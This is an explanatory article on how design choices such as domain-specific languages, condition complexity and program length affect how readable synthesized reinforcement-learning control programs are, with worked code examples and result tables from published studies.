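# Design choices that make synthesized control programs easier to read

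## What a synthesized control program is, and how readability and performance are measured

A synthesized control program is source code or a decision tree that an algorithm or a language model produces to control something, such as a robot, a game character or a valve in a chemical plant. It implements a policy, the rule that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. Most learned policies are neural networks, whose numerical weights are hard for people to interpret. A program seems preferable when someone must check a controller before it runs, repair it later or answer for what it did. Papers on synthesized programs often describe them as readable, but few studies test that claim. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, observed that researchers commonly presented a few programs and asserted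 that people could interpret them.

A synthesized program's readability depends partly on design choices, which are settings of the synthesis process, or steps after it, meant to help the reader. Designers can choose a small language, keep each condition simple, limit the program's length, round the constants, name intermediate values and tidy the finished code. Judging any of these choices requires measuring both how well people read the program and how well it does its job.

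### Policies, return and the routes to a program

Most work on synthesized control programs belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from a reward signal. At each time step the controller observes the state of its surroundings, acts and receives a number, the reward. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in one episode, that is, one run of the task from start to finish. Training usually maximizes a discounted version of it, which Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, write as

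R(π) = E[ Σ γⁱ · Rᵢ ]

Here π is the policy, Rᵢ the reward at step i, γ a constant below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E the average over chance events. Evaluations of a finished program more often report the total reward without γ, averaged over many episodes.

One way to synthesize a control program is to search through possible programs, running candidates on the task and moving towards those that score well. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies (2021)* introduced LEAPS, which does this in Karel, a teaching language for controlling a robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. LEAPS first learns to encode programs as lists of numbers. It then samples lists, decodes them into programs, runs them to measure their rewards and shifts its sampling towards the best.

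Distillation starts from a neural network that already performs well and fits a simpler policy to its actions. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe the variant that worked best for them on simple control tasks. The network first controls the system while the algorithm records states and actions, then fits a tree or a linear formula to reproduce them. Next, the simpler policy takes control, the network supplies the action it would have taken in every state the policy reaches, and the algorithm refits the policy to the enlarged record. The extra rounds matter because the simpler policy's mistakes lead to states the network never visited. Verma and colleagues combine distillation with search. Their algorithm looks through programs that fit a prescribed outline for the one whose outputs are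 closest to a network's.

A language model can also write the program directly from a description of the wanted behaviour and the programming language. Bashir and colleagues had GPT-4 write game-playing policies this way, but only as a step in computing LINT, a readability score that involves no human readers.

### A program with nothing hidden

Kohler and colleagues print a policy for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car too weak to climb a hill must rock back and forth in a valley until it reaches a flag on the right. The lines below choose the action. They keep the numbers and the logic of the original, with the terms of each sum in another order and a shorter name for the running maximum:

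```python
y0 = 0.575 - 30.830*s[1] + 0.969*s[0]
y1 = -0.63 + 22.592*s[1] - 0.205*s[0]
y2 = 0.054 + 8.237*s[1] - 0.763*s[0]
action = 0
best = y0
if y1 > best:
    action = 1
    best = y1
if y2 > best:
    action = 2
```

The car's position is `s[0]` and its velocity is `s[1]`, which is negative when the car rolls left. The first three lines compute a score for each action: `y0` for pushing left, `y1` for coasting, and `y2` for pushing right. Each score is a weighted sum of position and velocity plus a constant. The next two lines start with the left push as the selected action and store its score as the maximum so far. The first `if` switches to coasting and updates the maximum when `y1` is higher. The last `if` switches to the right push when `y2` exceeds the stored maximum. A surrounding loop, left out above, feeds in the state and carries out the action at every time step.

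With the car at rest near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the program pushes right. If the car is rolling left at a velocity of −0.01, they become 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, and the program pushes left.

Anyone with a calculator can do this, but seeing the strategy takes algebra. Subtracting `y0` from `y2` shows that the right push beats the left push whenever the velocity exceeds roughly 0.044 times the position plus 0.013. At position −0.5 that threshold is about −0.009, so the program pushes right unless the car is rolling left faster than that. It pushes with the motion to build up the swing, which is the sensible way to solve the task, but a reader won't find this strategy written in any line of the code. Oddly, at position 0.4, close to the flag, the left push scores highest even when the car is still moving right at 0.02. Perhaps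 the car never enters that state under this policy, but a reader who skims the code would not suspect that the rule exists.

Kohler and colleagues compare their listing, which writes out the arithmetic, with a version that loads the same kind of policy from a file and hides the arithmetic behind a `predict` function. Writing out the arithmetic helps, but only to a limited extent. Bashir and colleagues point out that a neural network is itself a program, in a language whose commands add layers and nodes, yet printing one in full would not help a reader. Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, ask that policies be compact enough to read and simulate as well as explicit in form. Even a weighted sum can fail that requirement. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), an essay by Zachary Lipton, argues that a person cannot work through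 a linear model with a great many inputs.

### Three things a reader may have to do

Readability is how well a person who reads a program can predict, explain or correctly change what it does. Each of these abilities is a different test of readability.

To test whether people can predict what a program will do, an experimenter gives them the program and a state and asks which action it would take. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this forward simulation. The correct answer is the program's action, even if that action is a bad one. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, ran such a test with 50 people. They distilled a network that plays the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man into a decision tree, gave participants the tree and four game states, and recorded their answers, the time they took and a trust rating. All 50 read the same tree,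 so the results don't show which of its properties helped or hindered them. It is also uncertain which tree they read, because the questions list feature values in the thousands, while the thresholds on the paper's example path range from 0.81 to about 20.

Explanation is harder to score, because someone has to decide what counts as a correct account of a strategy. *Summarization Programs (2022)*, a paper on models that condense text by running small programs, avoided this problem by asking readers to predict the program the model would use on a new document. It argued that an explanation should convey the model's reasoning. The method could also work for control programs, but the study had only three readers, all of them co-authors.

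In an editing test, people change a program to achieve a stated effect. The LEAPS paper reports one with three people who could program but had never seen the Karel tasks. They had half an hour to edit each of three mediocre programs. They could first change up to five statements, then start again and change up to three. The table gives the average returns, where the maximum is 1.

| Karel task | Original program | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
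|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The paper summarizes this as average improvements of 97.1% and 125%. FourCorner accounts for most of both percentages because its starting return was very low; in absolute terms, the average gains in return are about 0.32 and 0.41. The editing screen also showed participants the reward of each attempted change, so some of the improvement may come from trial and error. Nobody edited a program of another style for comparison. The experiment does show that people new to the language could repair these programs in half an hour with feedback.

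Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others, because they use different parts of a program. Predicting a single action from a decision tree means following one path from the root to a leaf, and a tree with hundreds of branches may still have short paths. Explaining the strategy means reading the whole tree. Kohler and colleagues therefore distinguish the effort of reproducing one computation from the effort of reading the entire policy. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees (2022)* similarly notes that every part of its trees stays understandable however large they grow, but that a person can understand a whole tree only if it is not too deep.

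A reader can follow the Ms. Pac-Man tree and correctly predict that it will choose action 7, but can't explain the choice in terms of ghosts or pellets. The tree's conditions, such as "F13 ≤ 0.81", test features that a neural network extracted from the screen, and nobody knows what F13 stands for. When Qian and colleagues had a language model put the decision into words, it only repeated which features were above or below their thresholds. Their tree for LunarLander, a landing game, tests vertical speed and angular velocity, so the path itself reads as an explanation.

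How easy a program is to edit doesn't always match how easy it is to understand. One repaired FourCorner program in the LEAPS paper still contains more than twenty consecutive right turns from the original, with a working loop added at the end. The editor raised the return without having to explain the turns. The MountainCar program is harder to edit than to understand. Someone who wants the car to push right a little sooner might raise the constant 0.054 in `y2`, but that would also shrink the set of states in which the car coasts, because `y2` competes with `y1` as well.

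Many studies ask people how clear a program seems, or how far they trust it. These ratings are easy to collect, but they are weaker evidence than measured accuracy or time. A reader can misread a program with full confidence, and may rate a familiar layout highly even if it doesn't make anything easier to work out. Trust also depends on how well the program plays. The top of the scale that Qian and colleagues used stands for full reliance on the model's decisions, and a person could reasonably give that score to a good player whose code they cannot follow. Accuracy and time still need to be read together, since people can be more accurate by taking longer. Accuracy also needs to be compared with a guessing rate, since a program that nearly always takes the same action is easy to predict without reading it.

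### Grades of evidence

Evidence about readability comes in three grades. Direct evidence comes from tests in which people read synthesized control programs, as in the studies of Qian and colleagues and of LEAPS. Indirect evidence comes from tests in which people read other things, such as ordinary code, formulas, classifiers or the text-summarizing programs above. Proxies are measurements that don't involve people, such as the number of nodes in a tree, the time a computer needs to run the policy, or a score from a language model.

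Doshi-Velez and Kim instead classify evaluations by how realistic the task is. In the strongest type, real users do their real job with the system. In the next, lay people do a simplified version of that job, and the last type involves no people. Direct evidence, in the sense used here, can therefore still come from an artificial task. For example, fifty volunteers might trace a pruned tree for an arcade game, which is very different from a plant engineer deciding whether to let a controller run.

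Indirect evidence, from people reading other kinds of models, applies to control programs to the extent that the reading tasks are similar. The reader of a loan classifier has a single decision to understand, whereas a control program acts repeatedly and each action changes the next state, so its reader may need to follow consequences over time.

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, proxies are appropriate for a class of models that experiments with people have already validated. Researchers often skip those experiments. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope (2026)* defines a model as simulatable if a human can inspect all of it and calculate its output. It makes decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, a measurement that involves no people. The limit may well be a good one, but a depth of five means only that the longest path has five conditions, which may still mean nothing to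 the reader. Bashir and colleagues propose a proxy themselves, but still hold that user studies should be the gold standard.

### What it takes to isolate one design choice

To test whether capping a tree's depth helps readers, an experimenter can synthesize programs for the same task with and without the cap, using the same search budget (the same number of candidates or the same amount of simulated experience). Each condition needs several programs because synthesis is partly random. The experimenter then randomly assigns comparable readers to the two sets, gives them the same reading tasks, and compares their accuracy and time, along with the returns of the programs they read. If each person reads both kinds, the order has to vary between people. In the LEAPS experiment, everyone made the five-edit attempt first, so anything they had learned by then could have affected the three-edit results.

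Papers more often compare two complete methods, which leaves the cause of any difference unclear. On StairClimber, a Karel task about climbing a staircase, LEAPS scored 1.00 and VIPER, a method that distills a network into a decision tree, scored 0.02. The paper attributes the gap to loops, which Karel programs can contain and decision trees cannot. That is plausible, but LEAPS also searches for reward directly, while VIPER copies a teacher and can hardly do better than it. On Harvester, where the robot must collect a marker from every cell, VIPER scored slightly higher, 0.51 to 0.45. Comparing the readability of the two methods' programs would raise the same problem. If people understood the Karel programs better, the reason might be the loops, command names such as `turnLeft`, or a difference in length. Kohler and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause by holding the teacher network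 and the copying algorithm fixed and varying only the form of the student, although they measure readability only by proxy.

A study must also measure readability and performance on the same programs. Qian and colleagues print their trees only to a depth of three, for legibility, but report returns for the full trees. The reported returns therefore don't measure how well the printed trees play.

### Measuring performance

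Raw returns mean little across tasks, because each task has its own scale. Normalized return rescales them so that a policy acting at random scores 0 and a reference expert, usually the neural network, scores 1:

normalized return = (R_program − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

In MountainCar, the reward is −1 for every time step until the car reaches the flag. With invented scores of −200 for a random policy, −100 for the expert and −115 for a program, the program's normalized return is (−115 + 200) / (−100 + 200) = 0.85, which means it achieves 85% of the expert's improvement over the random policy. A value above 1 means the program beats the expert, and a negative value means it does worse than the random policy.

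Some papers use other scales. Qian and colleagues divide the program's return by the network's without subtracting a baseline. With the figures above, that method would give −115 / −100, or 115%, so the worse policy would appear to beat the expert. On LunarLander it yields values from −1,471% to 198%, which are hard to interpret without the raw returns. The LEAPS paper scales rewards by the range each task allows, without using an expert. A score of 0.8 can therefore represent quite different performance in different papers.

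Fidelity, the share of states in which a distilled program takes the same action as its network, is not a substitute for measuring return. For one LunarLander network, Qian and colleagues found that a decision tree agreed with the network in 78% of states and a logistic regression, a model built from weighted sums, agreed in 73%. Yet the tree earned 45.6% of the network's return, while the regression earned 198.4%. A few wrong actions at a critical moment can crash a lander, and some departures from a mediocre network's choices are improvements.

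A design choice can also have drawbacks that return does not measure, such as longer search time or jerky control. Two programs with equal returns may have needed very different numbers of trial runs, and a method such as that of Verma and colleagues has to train a neural network before its search begins. The MountainCar program switches from a full push left to a full push right as soon as one score overtakes the other, which carries no penalty in a simulation but would wear out a motor. In the car-racing simulator that Verma and colleagues used, the reward depended on speed, angle and position, so it did not directly penalize abrupt steering. Their programs earned less reward than the neural networks but drove more smoothly, tolerated more sensor noise and transferred more easily to tracks not used in training.

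Policies with identical returns can behave very differently in unfamiliar conditions. On Maze, a Karel task, a LEAPS program and a neural network given the same local information both scored 1.00 on an 8 by 8 grid. On a 100 by 100 grid, without further training, the program still scored 1.00 but the network scored 0.04. A design choice that makes a program easier to read could also do damage that appears only outside the training conditions, for instance by removing a branch that never ran during training.

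### When each design choice acts

A design choice that acts before or during synthesis affects which program the search finds, so for a fair test the experimenter has to repeat the whole synthesis with and without it. A change made after synthesis is easier to test, because the experimenter can compare two versions of the same program. Some of these later changes are exact, meaning they keep the action the same in every possible state. Others are lossy, meaning they may alter some actions to make the program smaller.

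| Design choice | When it acts | Can it change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the program | Before synthesis | Yes. It determines which policies a program can express at all. |
| Complexity of single tests | During synthesis, as a restriction on the conditions that the search or the fitting may build | Yes. A simpler condition may separate the states differently. |
| Limits on length and depth | During synthesis, as a cap or a penalty; sometimes afterwards, by pruning | Yes. A policy that needs more room loses some of its distinctions. |
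| Rounded constants | Usually after synthesis; during it if the search tries only round numbers | Yes, mostly in states close to a threshold. |
| Named intermediate values | Before synthesis if the language supplies them, during it if the search invents them, afterwards if a rewrite adds them | No, if a name only replaces an existing expression. Yes, if the names alter what the search finds. |
| Simplification after synthesis | After synthesis | No, if it is exact. Yes, if it is lossy. |

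## Choosing the language the programs are written in

To search for control programs, many researchers design a domain-specific language (DSL) instead of using Python or Java. A DSL is a small programming language whose commands and values suit one kind of task. Its design determines which observations a program can use, which actions or subroutines it can call, and what kinds of branches, loops and memory it can have. Each of these decisions affects what a reader has to understand and which policies the search can find.

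### What a grammar decides

Designers usually write these decisions down as a grammar, a set of rules for building programs. The grammar below covers most of Karel, the robot language in which LEAPS searches, with simpler punctuation than the original:

```
statement ::= action
            | statement ; statement
            | if condition then statement
            | while condition do statement
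            | repeat number times statement
condition ::= frontIsClear | leftIsClear | rightIsClear
            | markersPresent | not condition
action    ::= move | turnLeft | turnRight | putMarker | pickMarker
number    ::= 0 | 1 | ... | 19
```

Vertical bars separate the alternatives. A program starts as `statement`, and each category is replaced with one of its alternatives until only commands remain. For example, `while frontIsClear do move` is a complete program that walks the robot up to the wall in front of it.

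If the designer leaves out `while`, the nearest short replacement is `repeat 19 times if frontIsClear then move`. It has the same effect on an 8 by 8 grid, but on a 100 by 100 grid the robot may stop far from the wall. The reader also has to work out that 19 is the largest number in the language and has nothing to do with the task.

The conditions cover only the robot's own cell and the cells ahead of it and to either side, so a reader can evaluate them without picturing the whole grid. But the robot can detect a marker only when standing on it, so no program in this language can steer it towards a marker detected at a distance.

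Observations are easier to read when they match concepts the reader already has. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) express chess strategies as logical rules, using terms such as `attacks`. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, takes only a few clauses to express. A chess player can check such a rule against their knowledge of the game, but nobody could do that with "F13 ≤ 0.81" in the Ms. Pac-Man tree.

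The choice of actions involves a similar trade-off. If the designer adds a command `goToWall`, the walking program shrinks to one word, but the reader no longer sees the loop and must trust that the robot stops in the right place. If `goToWall` replaces `move`, the language also can't express any policy in which the robot stops halfway.

Memory lets a policy act differently in identical surroundings. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, describe a policy for leaving a tight parking space. In one mode, the car drives forward to the left. When the gap in front falls to 0.30 or less, the policy switches to a second mode and the car reverses to the right. At the same position and angle, the car may therefore drive forward or backward depending on the mode, which a language without memory cannot express.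 But to predict the next action, a reader needs to know the current mode as well as the sensor readings.

### Why being a program is not enough

A policy written as a program isn't necessarily readable, though papers often infer that it is because people can read programs. As Bashir and colleagues argue in passing, a neural network is itself a program. A DSL could have a single command that adds a layer of nodes with given weights. The network that Verma and colleagues trained to drive a simulated racing car would take only a few commands in this DSL, but no one could read the resulting program. The network had three layers of 600 nodes, along with some smaller ones, and if those three layers are fully connected in sequence, there are 720,000 weights between them.

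A policy can be a program, written in a language that has readable programs, and still be hard to read. Bashir and colleagues used winning entries from the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entrants try to write C that is as hard to follow as possible. An ordinary C function that lists the proper subsets of a set takes 13 lines and is easy enough for a C programmer to read. The contest entry that does the same job takes about four lines of nearly impenetrable symbols.

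The choice of language still affects readability. A grammar that cannot express 720,000 weights, for example, rules out one kind of unreadable policy. But a claim of readability has to rest on particular features of the language and on evidence that those features help people.

Familiar keywords are weak evidence too, because designers can give them unfamiliar meanings. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, synthesize programs of the form "if B then C else E", where B is a weighted sum that the program compares with zero. Ordinarily a program runs one branch or the other. Theirs runs both and blends the results:

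output = σ(B) · C + (1 − σ(B)) · E, where σ(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−B))

If B is 1, the output is about 73% of the first branch and 27% of the second. If B is 0, each branch contributes half. This blending makes the output change smoothly with the weights, so a standard training method can tune them. But a reader who assumes `if` runs only one branch will predict the wrong action whenever B is close to zero.

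### A language built around standard controllers

In 2018, Verma and colleagues built an early and influential domain-specific language (DSL) for control. Its programs read histories of sensor values as well as current ones. The expression `peek(h, -1)` returns the latest value in history `h`, and `peek(h, -2)` returns the one before it. `fold(+, h)` adds up recent values (the last five in the racing experiments).

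The full language is too large to search, so the user also supplies a sketch, a narrower grammar for the task. For car racing, the sketch allows programs that switch between PID controllers, which engineers use throughout industry. A PID controller computes its action from the error (the difference between a target and the current reading), the sum of recent errors and the rate at which the reading is changing, each multiplied by a constant.

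The search produced an acceleration policy that follows this pattern. Its formula, with T standing for the target, is:

```
3.97 * peek(T - RPM, -1) + 0.01 * fold(+, T - RPM)
    + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
```

`RPM` is the engine speed. The program uses T = 0.44 when the following condition holds and T = 0.40 otherwise:

```
0.001 - peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0 and 0.001 + peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0
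```

`TrackPos` is the car's position relative to the middle of the track. The policy aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly on the centre line. A control engineer would probably recognize the formula's three terms at once, and the program uses only two of the 29 available sensors. The condition is harder to read than necessary because the sketch only allows conditions that test whether a weighted sum exceeds zero, so "within 0.001 of the centre" becomes a pair of inequalities that the reader has to combine. With a `between` test in the grammar, the program could have stated the condition directly.

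The lap times show what the language and the sketch did to performance:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program from the sketch | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program from the sketch, no `if` allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program from the full language | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

The program's laps took about 13% longer than the network's on the first track and 45% longer on the second, which was harder. The full language contains every program that the sketch allows, so its best program must be at least as good, but the search never found one there that could finish the race. A smaller language can improve the program that a search finds, even if it lowers the best possible performance. The sketch could have been smaller still on the first track, where a program with no branches was only 0.04 seconds slower.

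Verma and colleagues wrote that experiments could not easily demonstrate interpretability, and called their policies "human-readable by construction". They did not test the policies on readers, but they used software to prove facts about them. For instance, they proved that the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 between two steps if the recent engine speeds have hardly varied. Such proofs are a benefit of a compact language, but they don't require anyone to understand the strategy.

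The programs also transferred better, finishing four unfamiliar tracks on which the neural networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with a reward that gave half as much weight to forward speed. Only 13 of 30 attempts learned the first track, but 76% of those 13 networks finished one of its two unseen test tracks and 69% finished the other. Only 4 of 15 attempts learned Aalborg, but all four networks finished both of its test tracks. This result weakens the case that the programs transferred well because of the language.

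### Priority hidden in the order of loops

A short program in a small language can still mislead. In MicroRTS, a strategy game, two players control units that gather resources, build structures, train more units and fight. Synthesized policies for the game often use the Microlanguage, a DSL with loops over the player's units and commands such as `train`, `build` and `harvest`. Here are two fragments in its style, with most of the arguments left out:

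```
for (Unit u)
    u.train(Worker)
for (Unit u)
    u.build(Barracks)
```

```
for (Unit u)
    u.train(Worker)
    u.build(Barracks)
```

Bases train Workers, Workers build Barracks, and both actions use the same resources. In the first fragment, every unit can train a Worker before any unit can build, so training has priority. In the second, each unit receives both commands before the loop moves to the next unit. If a Worker comes before the Base in the list, it can spend the resources on a Barracks and leave too little for training. Both fragments contain the same commands in the same order, and priority isn't written explicitly in either.

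The Microlanguage has another rule that isn't visible in the code. Once a unit has an action for the current step, later commands cannot replace it, so a Worker that accepts a `harvest` command will ignore an `attack` command on the next line. Programmers may well expect the opposite, because in most languages a later assignment overwrites an earlier one.

The synthesized program that Bashir and colleagues print is harder to read than these fragments. It has loops inside a loop, and all of them use `u` for the current unit. When an inner loop comes first, it runs through every unit before the outer loop's own commands reach any of them, which in this program gives training Workers the highest priority. A reader can work this out from the rules, but will probably miss it if they only recognize the commands.

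The same paper includes a human-written Java policy. To train a Light unit, a type of fighter, the Java code goes through the units and checks whether each one is a Barracks, belongs to the player and has no action yet. It then checks whether the player can afford the new unit. The Microlanguage needs only a loop and a `train` command because it makes these checks internally. Someone who knows the game would presumably read the shorter version faster, but the Java version shows the rule about existing actions, which readers of the Microlanguage have to remember. A designer could expose the hidden ordering by labelling each loop with its priority, which would add only a word or two per loop.

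According to Bashir and colleagues, programmatic policies had won this game's three most recent competitions, so choosing a program over a network need not weaken play.

### Scheduling with rules that factories already use

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies the idea to job shop scheduling. A factory has a set of jobs, each made up of operations that must run in order on particular machines. The aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible. Factories often choose the next job using simple rules of thumb called dispatching rules, such as picking the job whose next operation is shortest or the one with the most work left.

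Their system, ProRL, searches for programs in a DSL with five such rules as its only actions. The observations are five summary figures, such as the share of machines that are free. The only control flow is if-else, and each condition is a weighted sum of all five figures. ProRL alters the structure of a program at random, tunes the weights of each variant and keeps the best. It found this program:

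```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    fewest operations remaining
else:
    shortest next operation
```

A factory planner would recognize all three actions but would find the conditions harder to interpret. If LD is 0.2, AM 0.5, AO 0.1, JD 0.3 and ST 0.8, the first sum is about −0.87 and the second is about 0.38, so the program picks the job with the fewest operations left. The planner could do this arithmetic and still not see why that rule suits that moment.

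The names can also mislead a reader. LD stands for "machine load balance", but its formula divides the gap between the largest and smallest loads by the largest, so a high value means the loads are badly balanced. JD and ST, which also have "balance" in their names, work the same way. A planner who relied on the names would read the signs of three of the five weights backwards.

The schedules perform well on a standard set of benchmark problems. Each entry below is the average percentage by which their completion times exceed the best known ones, so lower is better.

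| Jobs × machines | Best of the five rules | Network choosing among the rules | ProRL program | Best neural scheduler without the rules | Conventional solver, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71 | 16.96 | 9.14 | 6.50 | 0.02 |
| 30 × 20 | 23.44 | 20.83 | 14.87 | 12.70 | 2.80 |
| 50 × 20 | 16.57 | 16.67 | 7.08 | 6.70 | 2.80 |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74 | 7.06 | 1.02 | 1.70 | 3.90 |

The third column gives the most informative comparison, because that network chose among the same five rules and trained for the same number of episodes. The program beat it at every size. Neural schedulers that build or improve schedules directly did better than the program on the three smaller sizes. The program can only switch between five rules, so it cannot produce every schedule, which may account for some of the difference.

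Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for every problem instance, which took about 22 minutes on average. A planner would therefore have to read a new program for each new set of jobs, instead of learning one and using it for months. They limited programs to a depth of 4 to keep them readable, and had a language model explain the program above in words. They left tests with human readers to future work.

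### What experiments with readers have found

The best evidence that DSLs help readers is indirect and comes from ordinary software. Kosar, Oliveira and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing General-Purpose and Domain-Specific Languages*, tested 36 second-year computer science students on programs that lay out windows, buttons and text fields. Each student answered 11 questions about programs in XAML, a DSL for such interfaces, and 11 matching questions about C# code that used the Forms library. One group started with XAML and the other with C#. Excluding one incomplete submission, the average success rate was 64% for XAML and about 43% for C#.

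The gap varied a great deal with the task:

| Task | XAML | C# with Forms |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the result that a given program produces | 77% | 70% |
| Choose another program with the same result | 39% | 27% |
| Spot statements that are valid but make no sense | 35% | 39% |
| Add a function to a program | 80% | 29% |
| Remove a function | 69% | 41% |
| Change a function | 66% | 30% |

Students did only 7 percentage points better with the DSL, XAML, than with C# Forms when choosing a program's result, the task closest to predicting what a control program will do. The DSL's lead was far larger when they had to edit programs. Students did better with XAML even though they rated their knowledge of it at a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 4 for C# Forms. Familiarity should have favoured C#, so the study may understate how much a DSL can help readers who know it well.

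*Program comprehension of domain-specific and general-purpose languages* (Kosar, Mernik and Carver, 2012) extended the work to three experiments in different domains. Readers were again more accurate and more efficient with the DSL. The DSL still had an advantage in a 2018 replication, where participants worked in a programming environment instead of on paper and each used only one kind of language, which ruled out carry-over between the two. Wilson (2021), reviewing that replication in *Program Comprehension of Domain-Specific and General-Purpose Languages*, found it persuasive enough to put the burden of proof on sceptics. He also wanted a comparison of well-designed and badly designed DSLs.

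*Model Transformation Languages under a Magnifying Glass* reports no such benefit in an experiment on languages for converting one structured description of software into another. The 78 participants solved 231 tasks in ATL or QVT-O, which are specialized for this work, or in Xtend, a modern general-purpose language. The specialized languages had no statistically significant advantage overall, although they seemed to help with some operations, such as copying objects. One possible reason for the different outcome is that this experiment used a better general-purpose language, since a DSL's advantage depends on how awkward the same task would be without it.

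These results apply only partly to control programs. People wrote the programs in these experiments, or at least designed them to make sense, whereas a search doesn't favor code arranged in the order a person would choose. The XAML files described static windows, so readers didn't have to follow a program's effects over time. XAML also came from a large company with documentation and tools, while a research DSL may have only a page of grammar and a few users. The finding about editing probably transfers best, since a controller, like a window, is easier to change when one command corresponds to one effect. The three newcomers who repaired Karel programs in the LEAPS experiment are consistent with this, but the experiment didn't compare Karel with another language.

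### The price of a restricted language

Experiments in Karel give a rough measure of how much narrow observations lower scores. Rajabpour and colleagues compared a network that saw the entire grid with a simpler one that received only a narrow view and its own previous action. On Harvester, the marker-collecting task, the first network scored 0.90 and the second 0.59. LEAPS, whose programs have the same kind of narrow view, scored 0.45. The two networks also differed in architecture, so the view may not explain the whole gap between them.

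The restriction helped on other tasks. The network with the narrow view scored 1.00 on TopOff, against 0.32 for the network with the full view. It also kept its perfect scores on four tasks when the grid grew to 100 by 100, including Maze, on which the network in the LEAPS paper had failed. The programs' success on large grids is therefore partly due to what the language allowed them to observe, and a designer can get that benefit without a program by restricting what a network observes.

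Designing the language also takes expertise. Someone had to know that PID controllers suit racing cars before Verma and colleagues could write the sketch. Hu and colleagues took their summary figures from earlier research on scheduling and list discovering such concepts automatically as future work. A new language may also need its own tools. Wilson mentions the lack of customized debuggers as one reason to doubt how well DSLs scale.

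A language can also hide knowledge inside its commands. Qiu and Zhu print a program that guides a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, through a maze. The program has three branches, each of which blends two of the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" in fixed proportions. The first is 95% "up" and 5% "left". A reader can tell roughly where the robot is going, but each command is a neural network that controls the legs, so the program doesn't show why the robot falls over if it does.

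The dispatching rules in ProRL are also hidden code, since a program only names them. But each rule can be stated in one sentence, and a planner can check it by hand on a small example. It is reasonable to hide a command's code when the reader can verify the command separately. The reader can't do this for the Ant's "up" command, and so has to trust whoever trained the network.

### Plain Python from a language model

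A language model can write a policy in ordinary Python, which removes one reason for having a DSL. Verma and colleagues needed a sketch because a search through a large language almost never found a working program. A language model starts from patterns in the code it was trained on, so it is much less likely to need such a narrow grammar. It is an open question whether people would find the Python easier to read. Krishnan and colleagues observe that research on learned strategies has concentrated on algorithms and representations, and much less on whether players understand the results.

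Python suits readers who already program because its `if` runs a single branch and later assignments overwrite earlier ones, as they would expect. It can also express policies that many DSLs cannot, such as one that keeps a list of places to revisit. Its drawback is that it doesn't limit what an action can depend on. Readers know without checking the code that no action in a Karel program can depend on a distant cell, but to rule this out in a Python program they have to read through the code, including any function it calls.

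The closest existing comparison is between the Java and Microlanguage policies that Bashir and colleagues collected, but they gave those programs to GPT-4, not to people. They warn that a language model may do badly on a DSL missing from its training data. A language model could therefore score Python or Java programs higher even where people who know the task would prefer the DSL.

A compromise is to ask the model for Python that calls only approved functions, such as `front_is_clear()` and `move()`, and to reject anything else automatically. Readers keep a familiar syntax and again know what the program cannot do. This approach resembles the C# library that did worse than XAML in the experiment by Kosar and colleagues, so familiar syntax alone may not be enough. However, the C# programs in that experiment were not restricted in this way, and the participants were not reading controllers.

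## How many variables a single test or formula may combine

A language's grammar also limits how many variables a condition can combine. In Karel, a condition is one sensor reading, such as `frontIsClear`, while each condition in the ProRL scheduling program adds up five weighted values. A condition that combines several variables is harder to read, but a program may need far fewer conditions of this kind.

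### One slanted line or a staircase

An axis-parallel test compares one variable with a constant, as in `speed > 3`. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several variables with a constant, as in `0.5*speed - gap > 3`. The names refer to the test's boundary on a graph with one variable on each axis, which is parallel to an axis for the first kind and can be slanted for the second.

The arcade game Pong shows why this matters. A player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball, so a sensible rule is to move up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle. Suppose both heights run from 0 at the bottom of the screen to 8 at the top. Here is the rule as one oblique test, followed by an approximation that uses only axis-parallel tests:

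```python
# One oblique test
if ball - paddle > 0:
    action = "up"
else:
    action = "down"

# Seven axis-parallel tests
if paddle < 4:
    if paddle < 2:
        action = "up" if ball > 1 else "down"
    else:
        action = "up" if ball > 3 else "down"
else:
    if paddle < 6:
        action = "up" if ball > 5 else "down"
    else:
        action = "up" if ball > 7 else "down"
```

The true boundary is the diagonal where the two heights are equal. The second program approximates it with a four-step staircase and moves the wrong way in 6.25% of positions, if all positions are equally likely. A staircase with n steps takes 2n − 1 tests and gets 1/(4n) of the positions wrong, so cutting the error to 1% takes 25 steps and 49 tests.

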